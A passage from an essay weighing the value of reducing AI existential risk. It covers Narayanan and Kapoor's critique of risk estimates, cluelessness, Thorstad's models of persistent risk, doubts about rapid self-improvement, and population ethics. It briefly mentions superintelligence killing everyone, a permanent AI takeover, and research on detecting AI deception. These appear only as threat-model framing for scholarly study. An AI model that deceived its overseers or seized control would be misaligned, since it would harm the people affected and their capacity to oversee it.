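*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) criticizes the whole practice of estimating this risk. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but superintelligence has no comparable record or theory. That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork expressed in numbers. They argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether the forecaster is accurate about very rare events. It would take hundreds of comparable cases to tell whether the right estimate was 1% or 0.1%. They would rather governments chose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

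Much of this seems right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that an estimate of 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

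But governments have to act on some view of the risk, and carrying on as before amounts to treating it as small. They may not need a precise figure. One commenter on Hanania's essay thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for much the same response. Another pointed out that some low forecasts probably assume that governments will intervene, so citing those forecasts as a reason not to intervene would be circular.

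How much the imprecision matters also depends on the rest of the calculation. The middle half of the AI Impacts answers spans a factor of 25, from 1% to 25%, while Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the future population span a factor of ten billion. Uncertainty about *r* is therefore a comparatively small problem for someone who accepts the total view. It matters more to someone who cares mainly about people alive now and has to compare AI safety with malaria prevention. Unlike an error in *r*, an error in *f*, the fraction of the risk that an effort removes, can turn a benefit into a harm.

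### Whether anyone knows which efforts help

The expert panel's figures, a 10% risk by 2100 with rapid AI progress and 2% with slow progress, don't establish how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. A panelist imagining slow progress may picture a world where AI proved technically difficult for everybody. If one government instead forced its own companies to slow down, research might just move elsewhere.

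Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) is the standard treatment of this kind of problem. Every act has countless effects that nobody can foresee. Helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive children and so which children they have. A descendant of one of those children might start or prevent a war. Greaves thinks such cases are harmless because there is no more reason to expect a war from helping than from walking past, so the possibilities cancel out. She is more troubled by cases with definite reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, which she calls complex cluelessness. For example, saving children from malaria affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good for the long-run future and that it would be bad.

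AI safety has the same problem. Training from human feedback, Christiano's own field, made models better behaved, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Fear of unsafe AI partly motivated OpenAI's founders, but the success of ChatGPT intensified the race to build more powerful systems. People still argue about whether the training method or the founding of OpenAI was good on balance.

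A program that seems to reduce the risk could easily turn out to increase it. Take the earlier example of a research program that cuts a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose it also makes AI more useful and so brings superintelligence forward by a month, leaving governments and researchers less time to prepare. Nobody has measured how much a month of preparation reduces the risk. If a month reduces it by 0.02 percentage points, the program still lowers the risk by 0.08 points overall. If a month reduces it by 0.3 points, the program raises the risk by 0.2 points.

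In the same proportions, Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of 100 lives saved per $100 becomes anything from 80 saved to 200 lost. A larger future population doesn't help, because it multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. A defender of the program might say that one research group barely affects the pace of AI. That may be true, but one group barely affects its safety either, and it is the ratio that matters. (A pause has the opposite difficulty. It buys time to prepare, but may hand the lead to a less careful developer.)

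### Acting without a clear answer

One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single estimate with a range, like a committee whose members each hold a different defensible estimate. Mogensen, in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), adds a rule called maximality: an option is permissible unless there is some one alternative that every member expects to be better. He concludes that people who care about the long run may not be required to prefer a highly effective malaria charity to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. In the research example, some members would expect the program to reduce the risk and others would expect it to increase the risk, so both funding it and refusing would be permissible. Maximality therefore undermines the claim that people have a duty to fund a program like this one, though it doesn't require them to give up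 on AI safety.

Some philosophers think imprecise probabilities are irrational. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes two bets on the same hypothesis. One loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the other has the payoffs reversed. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Yet someone whose probabilities for the hypothesis run from 10% to 80% could permissibly turn down each bet in turn. Elga's objection is good, but it doesn't show which precise number to adopt about a month of preparation. Two careful people could each pick one, disagree about whether the month does more good than harm, and have no way to settle the disagreement.

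DiGiovanni (2025), in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, thinks there is a deeper problem than imprecision, which is that people haven't conceived of many of the ways the future could go, or have conceived of them only in the vaguest terms. People can't assign a probability and a value to an outcome they haven't thought of. DiGiovanni doubts that the unknown possibilities cancel out, since there is no reason to think they are balanced, and concludes that impartial concern for all future consequences gives us no guidance about what to do. Critics can object that this would leave an impartial altruist with no reason to prefer preventing a nuclear war to starting one. DiGiovanni can reply that there are other reasons not to start wars, such as duties to the people they would kill. That reply leaves ordinary morality intact but doesn't support the argument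 from astronomical stakes.

A more practical reply is to look for robust actions, which help on every plausible account of the danger. Better security for the most powerful models might qualify, because it is hard to think of a scenario in which thieves would handle them more safely than their developers. Research on detecting deception in AI looks more robust than research that also makes AI more useful. But robustness is a matter of degree. Good tests for deception could reassure a company that would otherwise have stopped, and strong security could help a would-be dictator keep a monopoly on powerful AI. DiGiovanni argues that even these apparently safe strategies are not robust to possibilities we haven't thought of.

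The remaining reply is that extinction is a special case. Most effects of present acts may fade or get lost among others, but extinction is permanent, and preventing it makes an obvious difference to the future. This is fairly convincing for asteroids, because telescopes find dangerous objects and looking for them does little to make an impact more likely. Extinction caused by AI would also be permanent, but it is often unclear which acts make it less likely.

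If superintelligence is only a few years away, we are less clueless about the danger itself than we would be about a threat in the year 3000. Researchers can test a safety method on today's models and correct course within months. The causal chain from such work to the survival of people now alive is short enough to investigate. Researchers cannot similarly check what those people's descendants will do over the next billion years.

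## What later dangers do to the value of surviving now

If a war, an engineered pathogen or a later AI ended civilization a century after superintelligence arrived, a successful safety program would have extended civilization by a hundred years instead of a billion. Thorstad uses this point to challenge calculations of the value of reducing existential risk. He grants the total view and the use of expected value, so people who accept the moral premises of the priority claim have to respond to his calculations.

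### What constant risk implies

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) starts with a simple model from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. At a 20% risk, humanity can expect to complete four centuries, counting this one, so the future is worth 4*v*. At 0.1% it is worth nearly 1,000*v*. The model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, though the arithmetic would be the same for a permanent AI takeover that left nothing of value.

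Now suppose that a program cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the centuries that may follow, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The program's expected benefit is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The value of cutting the risk by a given percentage this century does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk gives the program more danger to remove, but it shortens the future that the program protects in the same proportion. Cutting the risk by 10% is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it for this century is worth only one century. That is still a lot, since with 10 billion people living in each century, a 10% cut is worth a billion lives. But a program that removes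 one trillionth of the risk is worth only a hundredth of a life, whereas arguments from astronomical stakes are meant to justify even tiny reductions.

Thorstad considers several ways to restore the larger estimates. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* at a constant 20% risk and 50*v* at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5*v* and 49,950*v*. Growth therefore raises the value of the cut far more when the risk is low than when it is high. Without growth, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of *v* at 20% risk.

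Superintelligence might raise the value of later centuries by more than these models allow. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a space civilization that lasts only 10,000 years could create enormous value, perhaps by running happy digital minds. If every century after this one were worth a thousand times as much as ours, the 10% cut would be worth 80*v* with the risk still at 20%. Someone who doubts that software can be happy has little reason to expect such a large increase.

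### A time of perils

Most people who think existential risk is high don't expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilizations passing through a "time of perils", in which they acquire the power to destroy themselves and either learn to limit it or perish. On this hypothesis, the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. A 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. A civilization that survives can expect about 10,000 more centuries, so the cut is worth about 200*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if the risk stays at 20% forever. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show what the same cut is worth if the danger lasts longer or falls less far.

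| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

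### Cumulative risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that well-known estimates go wrong by leaving out such later dangers. One is Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million of 10¹⁶ future lives. It assumes that if humanity survives the present risk, it will last the whole billion years.

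Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries. The chance of doing so is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000, where *r* is the period risk, the chance of catastrophe in a single century. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, the period risk must be no higher than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad's working paper prints 1.6, but his formula gives 1.8.) Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times as high. If it stayed at 20%, humanity would have about one chance in five billion of lasting even a hundred centuries.

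Thorstad adds that people today can reduce the danger in their own century and perhaps the next few, but can do very little about the danger a million years from now. If this generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million.

Ord replied in the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's program doesn't have to produce those safe centuries itself. There only has to be some chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that the risk will fall that low for other reasons. This is right, but the value of Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk depends on how large that chance is. At one in a million, the reduction would be worth 100 lives instead of 100 million. Ord thinks the true chance is much higher, and at 10% the reduction would be worth 10 million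 lives.

### The risks that a program leaves alone

A program aimed at one danger leaves the others in place. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated that reducing the risk of extinction from biological weapons would cost between ten cents and tens of dollars for each year of life saved. They assumed that $250 billion would cut that risk by 1% and that, without such an extinction, 10 billion people would live on Earth at any time for the next million years.

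Thorstad recalculates Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures with the other existential risks included. They used three models of biological risk, each giving a range. The table takes the highest risk from each range, which makes the program look as cost-effective as possible.

| Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Total risk 20%, biological risk cut in every century | Total risk 20%, cut in this century only | Total risk 1%, cut in this century only |
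|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 | $25 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 | $1,800 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 | $3,000 |

(A total risk of 1% leaves no room for a biological risk of 2%, so the $25 figure assumes 1%. Thorstad's paper prints $13, which is the cost at 2%.)

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. With these corrections, biosecurity is more cost-effective than those charities only when biological risk is at the top of the range and either the total risk is low or the program works in every century. But many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so biosecurity would still justify public spending at some of the corrected costs.

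AI safety does better in the same kind of calculation. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion spent on it would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. With a constant total risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives. The money would save 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 per $100, which is twice their figure for bednets. They had put the risk from AI at 0.1%. If it is 10%, as the median AI researcher now says, and the money still removes a hundredth of the risk, the result is five lives per $100. So Thorstad's correction removes AI safety's astronomical advantage over bednets but may not change which ranks higher. He allows that some work on existential risk might be worth funding for the benefit of living people alone. The ranking depends heavily on what the money would achieve, which is largely guesswork.

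### How many people there would be

Estimates of the future population often start from how many people Earth or the galaxy could support. Thorstad objects that people don't have children simply because there is room for them. The global fertility rate has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settled permanently at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

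On that projection, the AI spending just described would save about 0.03 future lives per $100 at Greaves and MacAskill's original risk estimate, barely more than the same amount spent on bednets saves now. Religious groups with large families might reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours didn't stop fertility falling elsewhere. But holding today's trends fixed for thousands of years is also a bold assumption. Ord thinks the number of people a place can support, though rough, is probably a better guide over millions of years.

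Even if humanity settles space quickly, the value of surviving now depends partly on how fast populations grow. Thorstad adapts a model by Tarsney in which humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Reducing extinction risk then beats spending on global health if the later risk is below 1.34% per century. When Thorstad instead supposes that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone leaves for the next star, five light-years away, the later risk has to be below 0.145% per century.

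This objection might not apply to digital minds, because their numbers wouldn't depend on anyone's wish to raise children. Thorstad notes that a digital population programmed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. He adds that someone moved by this prospect might want to put the safety of digital populations ahead of that of human ones.

### Whether superintelligence would end the danger

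*High risk, low reward* examines whether greater wisdom, greater wealth or settling space would bring lasting safety, but Thorstad leaves AI aside as too large a subject for one paper. This is a big omission, since superintelligence seems the most plausible way to end a time of perils. It might develop vaccines within days of an outbreak, or help rival states verify each other's compliance with a treaty. It might also help humanity settle many star systems, so that no single disaster could reach everyone.

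The danger from superintelligence itself may also be temporary. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes it from the danger of nuclear war, which lasts as long as the weapons do. Superintelligence might kill everyone when it arrives, but if people get through that transition, the risk may not come back. The essay concedes that some danger could remain unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all competitors. Such an AI might also suppress the other existential risks. (Its dominance would be a form of lock-in, with dangers of its own.)

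Thorstad's general reason for doubt is that people who think the risk is high usually attribute it to powerful technology, and later technology will be more powerful. Defenses can also be dangerous. A system that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, so Ord and others have argued against developing such a system. Similarly, an AI that can design a vaccine in a day might be able to design a pathogen just as quickly.

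He also doubts that coordination would reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people bears about a twentieth of the loss from extinction, so a world government would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent it, but cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% takes a 2,000-fold reduction. This argument seems incomplete, because coordination could do more than increase the motive for safety. Two rivals who both want to slow down may keep racing because neither trusts the other, and a verifiable treaty might end the race without making either care more about humanity.

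Wealth might help, since richer societies can afford to spend more on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, this spending eventually drives existential risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology, and that it assumes societies will spend the right amount on safety, which they haven't done so far. As for space, he doubts that a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth would be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". He accepts that settlements many light-years apart might protect one another, but expects that establishing them would take millennia. Even twenty centuries of waiting at 20% risk would reduce the 200*v* benefit to 3*v*. Superintelligence might make the wait much shorter.

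### Doubts about rapid self-improvement

Hopes for a quick end to the danger often depend on AI improving itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such claims need much stronger evidence than anyone has offered. Good ideas usually get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Improving computer chips at the same pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

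Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of the work of improving an AI became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. New chip factories and power stations take time to build, and physical laws limit how small and fast a chip can be. Thorstad also notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting.

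The evidence from 2026 partly supports Thorstad. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that it was mostly due to AI, which suggests that AI is now speeding up its own development faster than ideas are getting harder to find. But the most important stages of training still depend on people, which is consistent with a bottleneck. And a year of acceleration can't show that the process will continue through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad had made this objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who based his argument for an intelligence explosion partly on Alan Turing's success in designing early computers.

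*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes an intermediate position that fits this evidence fairly well. It argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could plausibly change AI's capabilities quickly and in ways that matter for safety.

A time of perils doesn't require an intelligence explosion. If the danger lasts two centuries instead of one, the benefit in the earlier example falls only from 200*v* to 160*v*, so a superintelligence that took fifty years to develop could be almost as valuable for ending the danger as one that took five. Slower progress does make it less likely that a single benign AI will outcompete all others, because, as Thorstad observes, it gives rivals time to catch up. Several competing superintelligences might keep one another in check, or they might carry on an arms race indefinitely.

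### What a modest chance of lasting safety is worth

Surviving can have a high expected value even if lasting safety probably won't follow. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that a benign superintelligence, space settlement or something unforeseen will secure humanity's long-term survival. Take 10%, and suppose that the risk otherwise stays at 20% per century. The same 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth

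0.1 × 200*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v* ≈ 20*v*.

That is a tenth of what the cut would be worth if safety were certain to follow, but 200 times what it would be worth if the danger were certain to persist. Averaging the two levels of risk first would give the wrong answer. At the average of about 18% per century, the cut would be worth only 0.11*v*, because the average leaves out the one scenario in which civilization lasts a long time. Ord makes a similar point with the nautilus, whose family has survived for about 500 million years. Even a 1-in-400 chance of lasting that long would give humanity an expected future of more than a million years.

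This is the best reply to Thorstad, and it succeeds against anyone who simply assumes that the risk will stay high. But nobody has a good way to choose the probability. *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses 5%, and when a reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgment. At 0.5%, the cut would be worth 1.1*v*.

The reply also assumes a great deal about the safe scenario. Safety has to arrive within a century or two and cover every serious danger, including ones nobody has thought of. It then has to last for thousands of centuries, with a large population living good lives throughout. One commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* pointed out that this greatly changes the original argument, which needed only a dangerous technology and many future people. The repaired version also needs a technology that can remove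 all the other risks if people use it well. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has little reason to accept this extra premise.

Most of the expected value also now comes from an outcome that probably won't happen. Ord suggests that critics might do better to accept the longtermists' averages and question whether those averages should guide decisions. A 10% chance is not negligible, but some defenders of the argument rely on far smaller chances of far larger futures, which raise a separate problem.

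In the example, raising the chance of lasting safety from 10% to 11% would be worth about 80*v*, four times as much as cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. Nobody knows which would be easier. Still, someone persuaded by the reply should care a great deal about what happens after superintelligence arrives, and might prefer work on durable institutions to work that only gets humanity through the next few decades. Ord has proposed a constitution for humanity that would give each successive generation a smaller share of a fixed budget of existential risk. Later generations would have to follow it for thousands of years without having had a say in it, and the present generation could not punish those that exceeded their share.

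## Whether people who may never exist count

Thorstad's calculations, like Bostrom's, include the happiness of people who will never be born if a catastrophe happens. Many people think the argument goes wrong here, since nobody suffers from never being born. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be.

A small example shows how much the main theories disagree. Ten people are alive now, and wellbeing is measured on a scale where a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If the ten avoid a catastrophe, each will have a lifetime wellbeing of 80, and 1,000 people with a lifetime wellbeing of 50 each will live after them. If they don't, they will die early with a lifetime wellbeing of 60 each, and nobody will live after them.

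### How the main theories rank extinction

On the total view, survival is worth 50,800 points, with 800 for the ten and 50,000 for the later generation. If the catastrophe happens, the total is 600. The difference is 50,200 points, and the early deaths of the ten account for only 200 of them.

The average view ranks outcomes by mean wellbeing. Here it favors the catastrophe, because the ten who die early average 60, while survival adds 1,000 less fortunate people and brings the average down to 50.3. If the later people had a wellbeing of 70, the average view would favor survival. But a proper average includes everyone who has ever lived. Suppose that 100,000 people lived before the ten, with a wellbeing of 20 each. The average view then favors survival, which raises the average from 20 to 20.3, while the catastrophe leaves it almost unchanged. It seems odd that the badness of extinction should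 depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Theories with this feature are called "non-separable", and critics have raised this objection to averaging views for decades.

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding up the total, so an extra person improves the world only if their wellbeing is above that level. With a level of 20, avoiding the catastrophe is worth 30,200. With a level of 60, it is worth −9,800, because the later lives fall below that level even though they are good for the people living them. Some philosophers use a range of levels and rank one outcome above another only when it is better at every level in the range. With a range from 20 to 60, neither outcome in the example is better than the other.

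Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view when there are enough people whom our choices don't affect. They argue that the actual number of such people may be large enough for this to matter in practice. Someone who adopts the average view to avoid caring about the number of future people may therefore have to care about it anyway.

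On a strict person-affecting view, which does not count the later generation, survival is worth only the 200 points the ten would otherwise lose. Most people who like this idea add the asymmetry, the claim that we ought not to create people with bad lives but have no duty to create people with good ones. If every later life is good, the asymmetry makes no difference. But suppose the later generation consists of 900 people at 60 and 100 people at −40, which still averages 50. If bad lives count against survival and good lives cannot make up for them, survival is worth 200 − 4,000, or −3,800.

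| Theory | Value of avoiding the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Total view | +50,200 |
| Average view, ignoring past people | −9.7 (the average falls from 60 to 50.3) |
| Critical level of 20 | +30,200 |
| Critical level of 60 | −9,800 |
| Person-affecting, without the asymmetry | +200 |
| Person-affecting, with the asymmetry, all later lives good | +200 |
| Person-affecting, with the asymmetry, 100 later lives bad and nothing to offset them | −3,800 |

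Most moral theories forbid killing ten people even to bring about a better outcome, so they would forbid causing the catastrophe even if the figure is negative. But the figures affect how much the ten should sacrifice to prevent it.

### The Repugnant Conclusion and the impossibility theorems

A well-known objection to the total view is that it can rank a world of barely tolerable lives above one with fewer, happier people. In the example, survival produces 50,800 points, but 60,000 people at a wellbeing of 1 would produce 60,000. A large enough population of such lives would outrank any other population, however large and happy. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and pictured the lives as consisting of muzak and potatoes. Digital minds could make it a practical problem, because running a vast number of barely happy minds might be cheaper than running a smaller number of flourishing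 ones.

Other theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but have a different problem. If we start with the same ten people at 80, adding 1,000 people at 50 lowers the average to 50.3, while adding one tormented person at −40 lowers it only to 69, so the average view favors adding the tormented person. With a critical level of 20, adding 1,000 people at 10 lowers the total by 10,000 points, while adding 100 people at −40 lowers it by only 6,000. Philosophers call this preference for adding tormented people over a larger number of people with good lives the Sadistic Conclusion. Lowering the critical level makes the problem less severe but brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, with a huge population living just above the critical level.

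Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows why the Repugnant Conclusion is so hard to escape. Start with ten people at 80.

1. Raise each of them to 81, and add 1,000 people at 1 who harm nobody. Everyone who already existed is better off, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the new world seems at least as good.
2. Now put all 1,010 people at 2. Total wellbeing rises from 1,810 to 2,020, the average rises too, and everyone has an equal share. That seems better.

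If the equal world is better than the unequal one, and the unequal one is at least as good as the original, then 1,010 people at 2 are better than ten people at 80. With enough newcomers, the same two steps work from any starting point. Anyone who rejects the result has to reject one of the steps, or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six theorems of this kind from weaker conditions that are harder to reject. Some replace the step about adding people with a ban on preferring miserable additions to happy ones. Each theorem shows that no ranking of populations can meet every condition on its list, but not which condition to give up. Greaves observes in *Population axiology* that every such theorem so far assumes that the Repugnant Conclusion, or something close to it, is false. The total view meets all the other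 conditions, so some philosophers argue that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion and distrust our horror at it. People who think morality is about more than good outcomes face the same difficulty, because Arrhenius has proved parallel theorems about what we ought to choose.

Thornley (2023) explains in *Papers in Population Ethics* that Arrhenius assumes a finite number of small steps can lead from any level of wellbeing to any other. A possible loophole is to deny this by holding that goods such as autonomy and meaning outrank any quantity of mere pleasure. But then some good life must be better than any number of only slightly worse lives, unless a great many populations are impossible to compare. Thornley also proves versions of the theorems about risky choices, and these hold even if the assumption is denied.

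### The case for person-affecting views

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The slogan rests on the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. If the 1,000 later people never live, nobody is worse off. On the total view their absence is still a huge loss, which can make people seem like mere containers for happiness.

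The asymmetry also has a rationale. Teruji Thomas, in a talk on *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019), explains it in terms of complaints. A person created to live in misery is a victim who can complain, while a happy person who was never created cannot. Johann Frick, in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), compares creating people to making promises. We have reason to keep our promises and to avoid making ones we will break, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Frick argues that our reasons to give people good lives likewise depend on those people existing. On this view, it is wrong to create someone who is bound to suffer, but there is no duty to create someone who would flourish.

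These views also have attractive practical results. They don't tell anyone to create new people instead of relieving the suffering of existing ones. Nor do they demand extreme sacrifices for people who may never live. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, imagines that eight billion people could make their wonderful lives barely worth living and so raise the chance of a future with 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. Anyone who maximizes expected total wellbeing would have to do it for an increase of about eight in 100 million. (Thornley prints a figure ten times as high.)

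On these views, when the risk from AI is worth running depends on the interests of people already alive, as in Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence. But someone who rejects the total view can still care about humanity's survival. Frick thinks humanity may be worth preserving for its own sake. Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, objects more broadly that people can value civilization without any theory of future populations' wellbeing, and warns that such theories encourage an unhealthy interest in other people's children.

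The main difficulty is making neutrality consistent. Greaves explains an argument from John Broome. Suppose adding a person with a welfare level of 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with a welfare level of 100. Then the two enlarged worlds must be equally good, although the person is far better off in one. Some philosophers reply that worlds with different people cannot be compared, but this implies that a future of bliss is no better than a future of torment if different people would live in each. Counting only people alive today has the same result.

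Extinction without any killing is also awkward for these views. Suppose the present generation will live wonderful lives whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless you put up with the small pain of scratching your finger. On hard views, which forbid creating happy people at any cost to existing ones, you must not scratch it, however many good lives depend on it. Soft views allow you to scratch it but don't require it. Reasons that have nothing to do with wellbeing, such as Frick's, might explain why you should, but anyone who gives that answer concedes that concern for the people affected is not the only thing that matters morally.

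### The non-identity problem

Suppose the ten avoid the catastrophe and must choose how to govern AI. Careful rules lead to 1,000 later people with a welfare of 50, and careless rules lead to 1,000 people with a welfare of 20. The choice also changes who is born, so the people at 20 would never have existed under the careful rules and can't complain about the careless ones. Yet the careless rules seem clearly worse.

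On narrow person-affecting views, nobody has a complaint. If the careful rules would leave each of the ten even one point worse off, these views favor the careless rules. Wide views compare the later generations as groups, regardless of who belongs to them, and so count a gain of 30,000 points from the careful rules. Wide views are much more plausible, but they weaken the original case for person-affecting views, because they imply that the careful rules are better without being better for any particular person. If the careless rules would lead to lives not worth living, even narrow views usually favor the careful rules, because the people living those lives would have a complaint.

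Greaves and MacAskill argue that preventing a bad future with a large population is good on most theories. A wide view supports preventing such a future even if the people in it would have mildly good lives, while a narrow view with the asymmetry supports it only to the extent that the aim is to prevent bad lives.

### Thornley's fission dilemma

Thornley has a more unusual objection to person-affecting views. Suppose Anna can live an undivided life with a wellbeing of 80, or surgeons can divide her brain and put each half into a copy of her body. If they divide it, she will have a wellbeing of 70 before the operation, and two people with all her memories and character, Lefty and Righty, will each have a wellbeing of 100 after it. Are Lefty and Righty new people?

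If they are, hard views forbid the split, because Anna loses ten points. But the split seems good for her. If only Lefty woke up, Anna would have survived with a wonderful life ahead, and it is hard to see how Righty's waking up too could make this a misfortune. A theory meant to serve the people who exist would forbid something that benefits the only person who exists.

One compromise is to count each of them at half weight. Suppose Anna would have 10 points before splitting into Lefty and Righty, who would then have 60 each. At half weight, the total is 70, less than the 80 she would have without splitting. Yet if only Lefty survived, with 90, the result would be better for Anna than not splitting. Adding Righty at 10 seems to do her no harm, and moving both to 60 raises the total and makes their shares equal. So the split is better for Anna, but the compromise rejects it.

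The remaining option is to treat Lefty and Righty as continuations of Anna and count them fully, but this brings back the problems of the total view. If everyone could divide into enough people with barely good lives, a view that adds up wellbeing would require them to give up their wonderful undivided lives. If people reproduced by splitting, as amoebae do, the present generation would have to ruin its own lives for a tiny chance of a vast future, just as on the total view. Thornley concludes that person-affecting views have little advantage over impersonal ones and still have problems of their own.

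Defenders can reply that sacrificing oneself for one's own continuations is much less troubling than sacrificing oneself for strangers who may never exist. Thornley doesn't share this reaction but admits to having no further argument about that case. Anyone who thinks the difference between benefiting existing people and creating new ones matters will probably accept the reply. It is less convincing when the same resources could either relieve one person's agony or give a second, contented person an extra copy, because benefiting the contented person seems a poor reason to leave the other in pain. This case could arise if people copy conscious digital minds.

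### The asymmetry when the future is uncertain

No real policy guarantees survival, but most theories of the asymmetry don't cover risky choices. Standard decision theory doesn't fit them easily because it requires a consistent ranking of all the options, while the asymmetry can imply that we ought to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Thomas proves that three fairly modest principles are enough to extend any theory about choices whose outcomes are known to risky choices. One is that multiplying everybody in a choice by the same number doesn't change what we ought to do.

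Thomas also addresses the worry that the asymmetry favors extinction, which arises because any long future will contain some bad lives. He distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only justify it. The 900 good lives in the example can't require the ten to create the later generation, but they might justify creating it despite the 100 bad lives. On that reading, the total in the table goes from −3,800 back to +200.

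The view that Thomas works out in most detail is wide and hard. It adds up the effect on people who will exist either way and the effect on future people as a group, so far as the group would be equally large under both options. Extra people count only if their lives would be bad overall. With risk, expected numbers take the place of actual ones. Suppose that the ten have a 90% chance of surviving and can do one of two things at no cost to themselves:

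- Raising the chance to 91% is worth 1% of their own 200 points, or 2. On the total view it is worth 502.
- Leaving the chance at 90% and raising the later generation's wellbeing from 50 to 51 is worth 900, even if the improvement changes who is born.

A person who accepts the asymmetry can care enormously about the far future, and ask people alive now to make sacrifices for it, without giving humanity's survival much more weight than the lives of those people justify. Thomas thinks a great many views would favor work to make bad future lives fewer and less bad.

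### The Saturation View

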